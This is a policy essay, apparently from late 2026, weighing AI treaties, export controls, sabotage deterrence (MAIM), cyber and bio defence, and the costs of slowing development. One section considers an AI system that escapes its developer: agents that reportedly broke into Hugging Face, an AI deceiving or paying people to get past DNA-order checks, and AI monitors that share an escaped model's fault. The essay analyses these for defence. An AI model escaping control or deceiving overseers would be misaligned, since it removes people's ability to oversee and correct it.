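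MIRI's publications differ somewhat on where to start. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. But the *Summary* (2026) of MIRI's paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably using it for a long halt. The draft agreement's staged path also starts with modest steps, such as tracking chips at home and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. This gradual route is more plausible, because governments can agree to count chips without agreeing about the risk of extinction, but it takes time that MIRI thinks the world may not have.

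### What people would give up, and for how long

A ban would delay whatever more capable general-purpose AI could contribute to medicine, science and the economy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that this is why most proposals plan for an end to the restrictions. Supporters reply that existing models and narrow systems would remain available, and that a delay only postpones the benefits, whereas extinction would rule them out permanently. Access to those systems would reduce the loss, but exceptions for medical AI cannot replace a general model that would have been better at research. Although humanity could still gain the postponed benefits later, patients who die during the delay would not.

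The delay could also become permanent by default. Fundamental amendments to the agreement require consensus in the council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place alone. The suggested conditions for ending the ban include a record of success at alignment, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that researchers can learn too little from weaker models, nobody may be able to build that record on the models the ban allows. The draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, which helps only if those runs are safe. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that year to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

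A long ban would also leave governments with powers to track researchers and supervise data centres, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because without a ban, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, people would live under surveillance without having escaped a greater danger.

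### Whether enforcement risks war

The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A secret run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would therefore formally count as an attempt, although anyone can already download that model. Under the draft, states must exhaust the alternatives before using force, except in an emergency. They must also limit collateral harm, explain themselves publicly and stop once the forbidden work stops. The council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

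Finke describes a less violent possibility, in which the members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would work only if the chips had suitable locks and a cheating member had no chips without them.

Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive coalition like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI also argues that war is a danger even without a treaty, since a government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence may attack. Inspections and a dispute procedure would give that government another way to respond. This is a good reply for states that share the fear. But a state that doubts the danger and regards superintelligence as a source of national power would see a strike on its data centres as aggression and might retaliate,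 possibly with nuclear weapons.

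## The case for keeping a national lead

Many American officials see advanced AI first as a source of national power. They most fear that a hostile or careless rival, usually China, will develop it before the United States does. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject this view but collect clear statements of it. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan makes global dominance its main goal. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Members of both parties hold this view. Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

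One version of the argument appeals to people who worry about safety. If a country is six months ahead of a careless rival, its companies can spend up to six months on tests and safeguards and still finish first. But a lead makes AI safer only if the country holding it is willing to give some of it up. Five months of testing would leave the country one month ahead, and it cannot slow down at all if it wants to keep all six. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth seems to prefer keeping the full lead, since he has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

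### Keeping chips from rivals

Export controls preserve a lead by slowing the rival. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China to hold back its military modernisation. A year later, it extended the controls to weaker chips and more countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). These rules applied to the physical chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud providers. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

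A new American rule on such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes the same way. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

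Each H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at most. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. With 750 chips, a run of that size would take at least

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{24}}{750 \times 10^{15}} = 4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 46 days. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the compute threshold in Californian law, would take more than four years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute abroad for a useful model, but not enough for one at the frontier.

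A company cannot easily avoid the rule by using a subsidiary or a middleman. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

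Smuggled chips aside, the rule still has some gaps. The limit counts data centres together only if they are linked, so a company could apparently rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. It could not combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for separate experiments. Officials will also decide on licences case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the rule could become much looser or stricter without any change to its text.

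China can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a suspension due to expire later in November.

### Pax Silica

The United States has responded to this kind of pressure with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to make technology supply chains less dependent on unfriendly countries. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race requires the best technology, the largest market share and secure supply chains. Pax Silica mainly addresses the last of these.

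On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026) with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", including knowledge as well as goods, from theft and illicit transfer. They also agreed to protect the ports, power supplies and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign next. The Netherlands matters because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

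The Pax Silica declaration proposes five working groups but sets no deadlines or penalties. Critics call the whole initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The partners also do not fully trust one another. Four days after the signing, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both came under new American licence requirements for advanced chips (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). China opposes the grouping on principle, and its foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, 2026).

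### Protecting models and research secrets

A rival that steals a finished model does not need the chips to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Companies can restrict which people and machines may read the parameters and limit how much data leaves the computers that hold them. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 100 days, which would give security staff some time to notice the theft.

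Research ideas are harder to protect because an engineer can carry them in her head. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of another developer's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges on roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a simple usage limit might not have caught them.

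American policy still concentrates on hardware. The November rule removed an unenforced Biden administration control on exporting the parameters of advanced models. The control covered legal transfers, so removing it makes theft no easier, but it leaves more of the job of protecting the parameters to the companies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Better security and chip controls may slow a determined rival without stopping it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed deterring such a rival through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that could give a rival sole control of superintelligence. They modelled this on "mutual assured destruction", the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

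Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against other targets. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider the threat credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have lax security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the attack comes before the rival succeeds. It can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible.

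To use the threat sensibly, a state must see what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to watch above all for full recursive self-improvement. It would rely on spying at first, and later on inspections and ways to verify where chips are. It also needs a long enough response window, which is the time it has to act after discovering that a rival is secretly advancing.

Why the threat should hold a rival back is easiest to see in a simple calculation. Suppose a successful project is worth $G$ to a state and costs $C$. Other states stop it with probability $s$, and do further harm $K$ when they do. The threat deters the state if

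$$(1-s)G < C + sK.$$

If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of pursuing it, sabotage that does no further harm must succeed more than 99% of the time to deter the attempt. If the sabotage would also do damage as great as the value of the prize, a success rate of about 50% is enough.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a serious dilemma in using sabotage to deter rival AI projects. Limited sabotage carries less risk of war, but it would probably only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. To deter a state that hopes for world dominance, its rivals might have to threaten much broader damage, which carries more risk of war.

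Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if a state defies it, because the state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by continuing. This is a plausible argument that sabotage would slow AI projects, but a less convincing one that the threat would deter states from pursuing them. The war games that MIRI describes fit this assessment rather well. In those games, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly.

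### Detection and red lines

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms. A state that counts chips could miss the next such advance. It could also mistakenly attack a data centre that its rival was building for ordinary cloud services. Spying helps, but an agent who learns how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how the rival built it, so the rival has good reason to treat the spying as theft.

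Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect that states would spy on and sabotage one another anyway, and that agreed procedures would make this less likely to escalate. Their answer depends on this prediction, which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that AI development lacks the visibility and clear red lines that made nuclear deterrence effective. A red line here is a step that would trigger sabotage.

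MIRI adds that a rival could automate its research little by little, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Events since then support this. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, according to METR's October assessment, but it would be hard to say when the company crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can be enough. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. But everyone can see when an attack shuts down a power grid, whereas research is automated gradually and inside a private company.

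Inspections would make it easier to tell whether a state has crossed the line, and proponents of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying might provide enough information at first, but it would have to do so while there is still time to respond. Most projections that Hendrycks and Khoja cite put that time at months to years, but it would be only days or weeks if Abecassis is right about how fast automated research could go.

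### Control of escalation

Researchers at RAND call the threat of sabotage coercive and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. In a crisis, both sides would probably claim to be defending themselves, so this argument would do little to calm the situation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects more specifically that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Protecting research secrets therefore works against MAIM, because the same security keeps out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but they do not say how a company should then protect a dangerous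 model from criminals.

A large lead also gives other countries more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can arrange something easier to verify. If MAIM worked, it would protect the United States from defeat, but no country, including the United States, could turn a lead into dominance.

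### The charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of a national lead usually want few limits at home, because American rules would not slow China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now chair of his council of science advisers, also suspects the motives of companies that ask for rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. By August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he was calling a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues.

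Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the economic argument that audits burden small companies more than large ones, because an audit costs much the same whatever the company's size. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carrier.

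Exempting small companies largely resolves the concern about audits. California applies its full set of duties only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, and for them the same audit would cost at most 1% of revenue. The airline example is a better argument against a licensing board with wide discretion. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most at risk, but it reports that Meta made over 60 billion dollars in profit last year while Anthropic has never had a profitable year, so Meta could pay for audits more easily. Limits on open-weight models might hurt Meta, but for a different reason.

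Sacks also says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's unpaid risk assessments and public criticism of Anthropic count against this charge, though having a neutral body assign evaluators would address it better.

In September 2026 David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking the government for anything in return. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, which contradicts itself. He accuses the two companies of wanting to form a cartel, then suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence, although an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may violate antitrust law. He also calls them a duopoly, but Google would be free to overtake them if they slowed down.

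Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict liability, which takes effect on 9 December and does not require victims to prove negligence. But Europe also has the AI Act. Amodei's November plan would keep existing liability too, so the disagreement is over whether liability is enough. It probably is for harms that a company can pay for, but the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth.

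### Trump's rejection of global rules

On 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control.

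Trump's position is a poor answer to the fear of a careless rival. An American lead does not make a Chinese laboratory more careful, and an AI system that escaped from one would not stay within China. To change how China develops AI, the United States needs either an agreement or some form of pressure. Verification is the remedy for possible Chinese cheating, and the rules can be narrow to avoid stifling useful products. Helberg told Pax Silica's members in June that governments should not approach AI primarily "through the lens of restriction", according to Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*. Yet the American chip rule restricts data centres worldwide, so in practice the administration accepts global restrictions as long as it writes them itself.

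### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. The space race ended when Americans reached the Moon, but AI competition has no such endpoint. Military advantages have historically been temporary, and a country could make an AI advantage permanent only by using it to conquer or disable its rival. They argue that officials who want that should say so openly.

They also argue that the leader helps its followers advance through diffusion, the spread of knowledge by publication, imitation, distillation or theft. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Secrecy may do little to prevent diffusion. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked,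 and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

A short lead could still be valuable. Suppose that a follower always trails by $d$ months and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every $D$ months. The leader's models can then complete tasks

$$2^{d/D}$$

times as long as the follower's. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would give a factor of 16. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent such a runaway advantage, and think that followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote in May 2026, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. That finding weakens their case somewhat, but a doubling of the pace is still far from an advantage that no rival could recover from.

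A national lead can last when a technology depends on factories, capital and practical skill that are difficult to copy. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples include stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, in which a few countries have stayed ahead for decades. These cases support controls on chips and chip-making equipment much more than they support deregulation. Arbel and Tokson see chip design, data centres and power generation as the way to a lasting lead, and none of these requires lighter safety rules for AI models.

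Even these measures can provoke the rivalry they are meant to win, because each government tends to see the other's investments and restrictions as hostile and respond with more of its own. The other government then takes this response as further evidence that it was right to race.

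## Can defences keep up with new capabilities?

A defence-first policy accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread, so it fails if attackers keep gaining more from new models than defenders do. For software, there is a theoretical reason to expect defenders to win eventually if they fix the flaws they find, but in 2026 they have mostly not managed to do so.

### How the balance shifts with investment

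Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software security, a system contains $N$ flaws. An attacker who makes an effort $A$ finds that many of them at random, and a defender who makes an effort $D$ finds and removes $D$. For efforts of up to $N$, the attacker can expect to end up with

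$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. Suppose that $N = 100$ and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10 flaws, the attacker can use about 9 of them, because the two sides rarely find the same one. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. At 90 the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a thinly held border has gaps for an attacker to break through and a fully manned one does not.

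Better AI tools have the same effect as attackers and defenders both putting more effort into finding software flaws. If the two sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

The model also assumes that defenders do their part. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in defence at all. Others may look for flaws and then fail to repair them. If the defender repairs only a share $r$ of what it finds, the attacker is left with

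$$A\left(1-\frac{rD}{N}\right).$$

If both sides put in equal effort, this number keeps rising until they have found every flaw, unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find ($r > 1/2$). Below that rate, more searching never helps the defenders.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover nearly every point of attack, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider unlikely in missile defence. Biology may be another exception. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. A general verdict on whether attack or defence has the advantage would therefore be of little use.

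### Simulated attacks and the lag of open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks and has AI agents attack them. One resembles a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours of work for a human expert. Another resembles an industrial control system and takes seven steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run completed 22. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, so attackers can partly compensate for a lack of skill by spending more on computing.

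By May, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both simulations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The simulated networks had no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so the result is a better guide to what could happen to a neglected network than to a well-guarded bank.

Once an open-weight model has hacking abilities, criminals can use them without supervision. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and later that year AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate this year's models and cover general ability, while defenders need an estimate for hacking. The gap may be wider for long attacks, because a model can do well on short benchmark questions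 and still fail partway through a 32-step attack.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, is the best-documented attempt to use this interval. Within about two months of its start in April 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and rate 6,202 of the suspected flaws as high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of these flaws. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as initially rated.

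Repairs have been much slower. The May figures below for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | about 5,080 |
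| Known to be fixed | 97 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to its public ledger of flaws, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Both checking and fixing flaws depend on human labour, which limits the pace. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The maintainers who receive the reports are often volunteers, and some have asked the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and found that 19 of the 34 he examined described no vulnerability, a far worse result than the 94% accuracy Anthropic claims overall.

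The Indian Express gives an average of about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average leaves out the flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Organisations with paid engineers do better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than the ledger records for all the other projects in seven months. Funding maintainers would probably protect more people now than a better model for finding flaws would.

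The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims. If he is right, early access gives defenders less of a head start than it seems, because attackers could find many of the same flaws with other tools. Others do sometimes find the same flaws independently, and in September the security firm VulnCheck counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

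### How much remains exposed

Suppose operators repair a fifth of the systems still exposed each month. After $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$0.8^{t},$$

which is 41% after four months and 21% after seven. If open-weight models needed seven months instead of four to catch up, attackers would find about half as many targets. The repair rate is an assumption, however, and real figures would change the result a great deal.

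Once a fix exists, large companies install it faster than this. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), a Red Hat manager estimates that the 500 largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. If a constant share of the still-unpatched companies installed the fix each day, about 5% would remain exposed after four months. Red Hat sells help with patching, so it has no obvious reason to understate the delay.

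Writing the fix takes much longer, at least for open-source software. Anthropic had counted 217 fixes by November. Even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, only 14% of those flaws had been fixed more than five months later, or about 2.7% a month. At that rate, 90% of the flaws would still be open after four months and 83% after seven. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without announcing it, so the true rate may be higher, but Anthropic would have to have missed about 900 fixes for it to reach 20% a month.

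The remaining figure is $t$, the lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks. Even if all these figures were accurate, the share of exposed systems would understate the danger, because an attacker can search thousands of organisations for one that is still exposed.

Cyber breaches may already be rising. UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards* (2026) cites a Reuters survey of 16 companies that handle or insure against cyber incidents. Some saw 30–100% more breaches in October than in earlier periods. The sample is small, and the increase could have causes other than AI.

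### The attack on new encryption standards

Repairing code does not help if the mathematics it relies on fails. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements. Two of them rest on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One described a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards.

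The number of operations the new attack needs grows more slowly with problem size than it does for earlier attacks, but the new attack is faster only for very large problems. As an invented example, suppose an old attack needs $2^{n}$ operations for a problem of size $n$, and a new one needs $2^{1000+n/2}$. The new attack is faster only when $n$ is above 2,000. At $n = 200$, it would need $2^{1100}$ operations, compared with $2^{200}$ for the old one.

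The real attack is similarly impractical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped to review the attack, explains that even $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) quantum operations would fall well short of what it needs against the weakest versions of the standards. A computer that had performed a billion billion operations a second since the beginning of the universe would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$.

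The discovery still matters for the long term. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which lack the extra regularity that makes the current standards efficient. The reviewers expect somebody to improve the attack soon but do not know whether any improvement could threaten the standards.

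Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November and sent drafts to the American government. Twenty-one cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such discoveries and advise on how to disclose them. Their assessment appeared on the same day as the papers. They told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

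The group's communication went less well. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to its website before the group had published anything, and rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption used by banks. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a group created to give calm advice caused alarm. A standing body with a known procedure could avoid causing such alarm next time.

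The lack of time would be much harder to fix. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect their most important systems with the new key exchange, and until 2035 for most of the rest. One reason the deadlines are so long is that many applications and devices ship with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each separately. If the attack had been practical, the cryptographers' two weeks of warning would have been far too short.

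Flaws in a cryptographic scheme are much easier to deal with if they are found before anyone depends on it. In June 2026 Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, about an attack on it. They withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the day after Anthropic published the result in July, as Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* recounts, and no production system had to change. As with software flaws, discovery with AI was faster than checking. The same article reports that Claude took about a week to develop another attack, on a weakened version of a common cipher, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

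### Evidence from biology

In biology, the main question is whether AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

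The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people across both groups completed the series, and the pooled estimate for a typical task ranged from a quarter less success with AI to more than two and a half times as much. The trial also does not show what the models of late 2026 would do.

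For a 2025 article in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used open-source AI tools to redesign known dangerous proteins on a computer, then checked whether the programs DNA suppliers use to screen orders recognised the results. The programs missed many of them. The researchers told the developers privately before publication, and the developers updated their programs. On average, the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

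Screening resembles software security in that a handful of developers can fix a flaw for many suppliers at once. Treatment is different because each new agent may need its own drug or vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### Why physical defences take longer

Fitting public buildings with filters and germicidal lamps takes years because owners need permission and money before work begins, and workers then have to install each one. If ventilation equipment lasts 20 years and owners improve it only when they replace it, about 5% of buildings would change each year, and half would still be unprotected after a decade.

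A government can buy and store masks within a year or two, but upgrading buildings takes longer. An emergency programme could speed up the upgrades, but it would have to start before anyone knew which pathogen to expect. Slowing AI development would give governments perhaps one more year to adapt, which is not enough time to upgrade buildings. Governments therefore have to justify physical defences by risks that already exist, such as natural pandemics.

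### When the adversary is an AI system out of human control

All the figures for the open-weight lag are for a human attacker who has to wait for a model to spread. An AI system that escapes from its developer doesn't have to wait, because it is already a frontier model. It may be one that the public has never used, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the worked example, $t$ would be zero and every system would still be exposed.

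Some other defences would weaken too. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system. Customer checks at a DNA supplier would be less effective against a system that could deceive or pay someone with a clean record to place the order, although checks of the sequence itself would still apply. AI monitors are risky if they are copies or close relatives of the escaped model, because they may share the fault that made it dangerous. For the same reason, operators should not rely on a copy or close relative to find and repair flaws in their systems.

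The defences most likely to hold are those that do not depend on who the attacker is or on trusting another AI, such as formally proven programs, backups on disconnected drives and manual controls at a power station. An intruder on the network cannot reach the backups or manual controls unless it persuades someone to connect them. These measures would limit the damage and help people recover, but someone would still have to find and shut down the other computers the AI had copied itself to.

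### What would settle the dispute

For software, the most important measurement is the share of systems still exposed when open-weight models catch up with frontier models. Testers would record which flaws each new frontier model can find in a fixed sample of real organisations, including hospitals and small agencies. They would test the same organisations again once an open-weight model matched it at hacking. If the exposed share fell over several generations of models, defenders would be keeping up, and there would be less reason to delay models on cybersecurity grounds. If it stayed near 80 or 90%, giving defenders early access would be failing, and only faster repair or a longer head start could help. AISI could also add live defenders with the best available AI to its simulated networks, to test whether a well-run organisation can stop an attack that a neglected one cannot.

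For biology, someone would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and many more people. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group. A clear null result from a trial of the larger size would greatly weaken the case for treating AI help to novices as an urgent danger, but only for the models tested.

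## What does slowing down gain, and what does it cost?

Slowing down gives defenders and safety researchers more time, but it also keeps today's imperfect systems in use until better ones arrive later. Whether it is safer depends on where the danger comes from. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of this trade-off.

### When delay lowers the total risk

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes two dangers. "State hazard" is the danger from having a system of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. "Step hazard" is the danger from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. If $F$ is capability, $\dot F$ the speed at which it grows and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard per month is

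$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of the system in use, and the second is the danger of that month's advance. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, $S$, halves their sum. If the total hazard over the whole period is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. This leaves the step hazard unchanged, apart from the effect of knowledge, but it prolongs the state hazard. Suppose a company pauses for a month and its safety researchers learn enough to remove a share $g$ of all later hazard. The pause lowers the total risk if

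$$g \times \text{(hazard still to come)} > \text{(state hazard during the pause)}.$$

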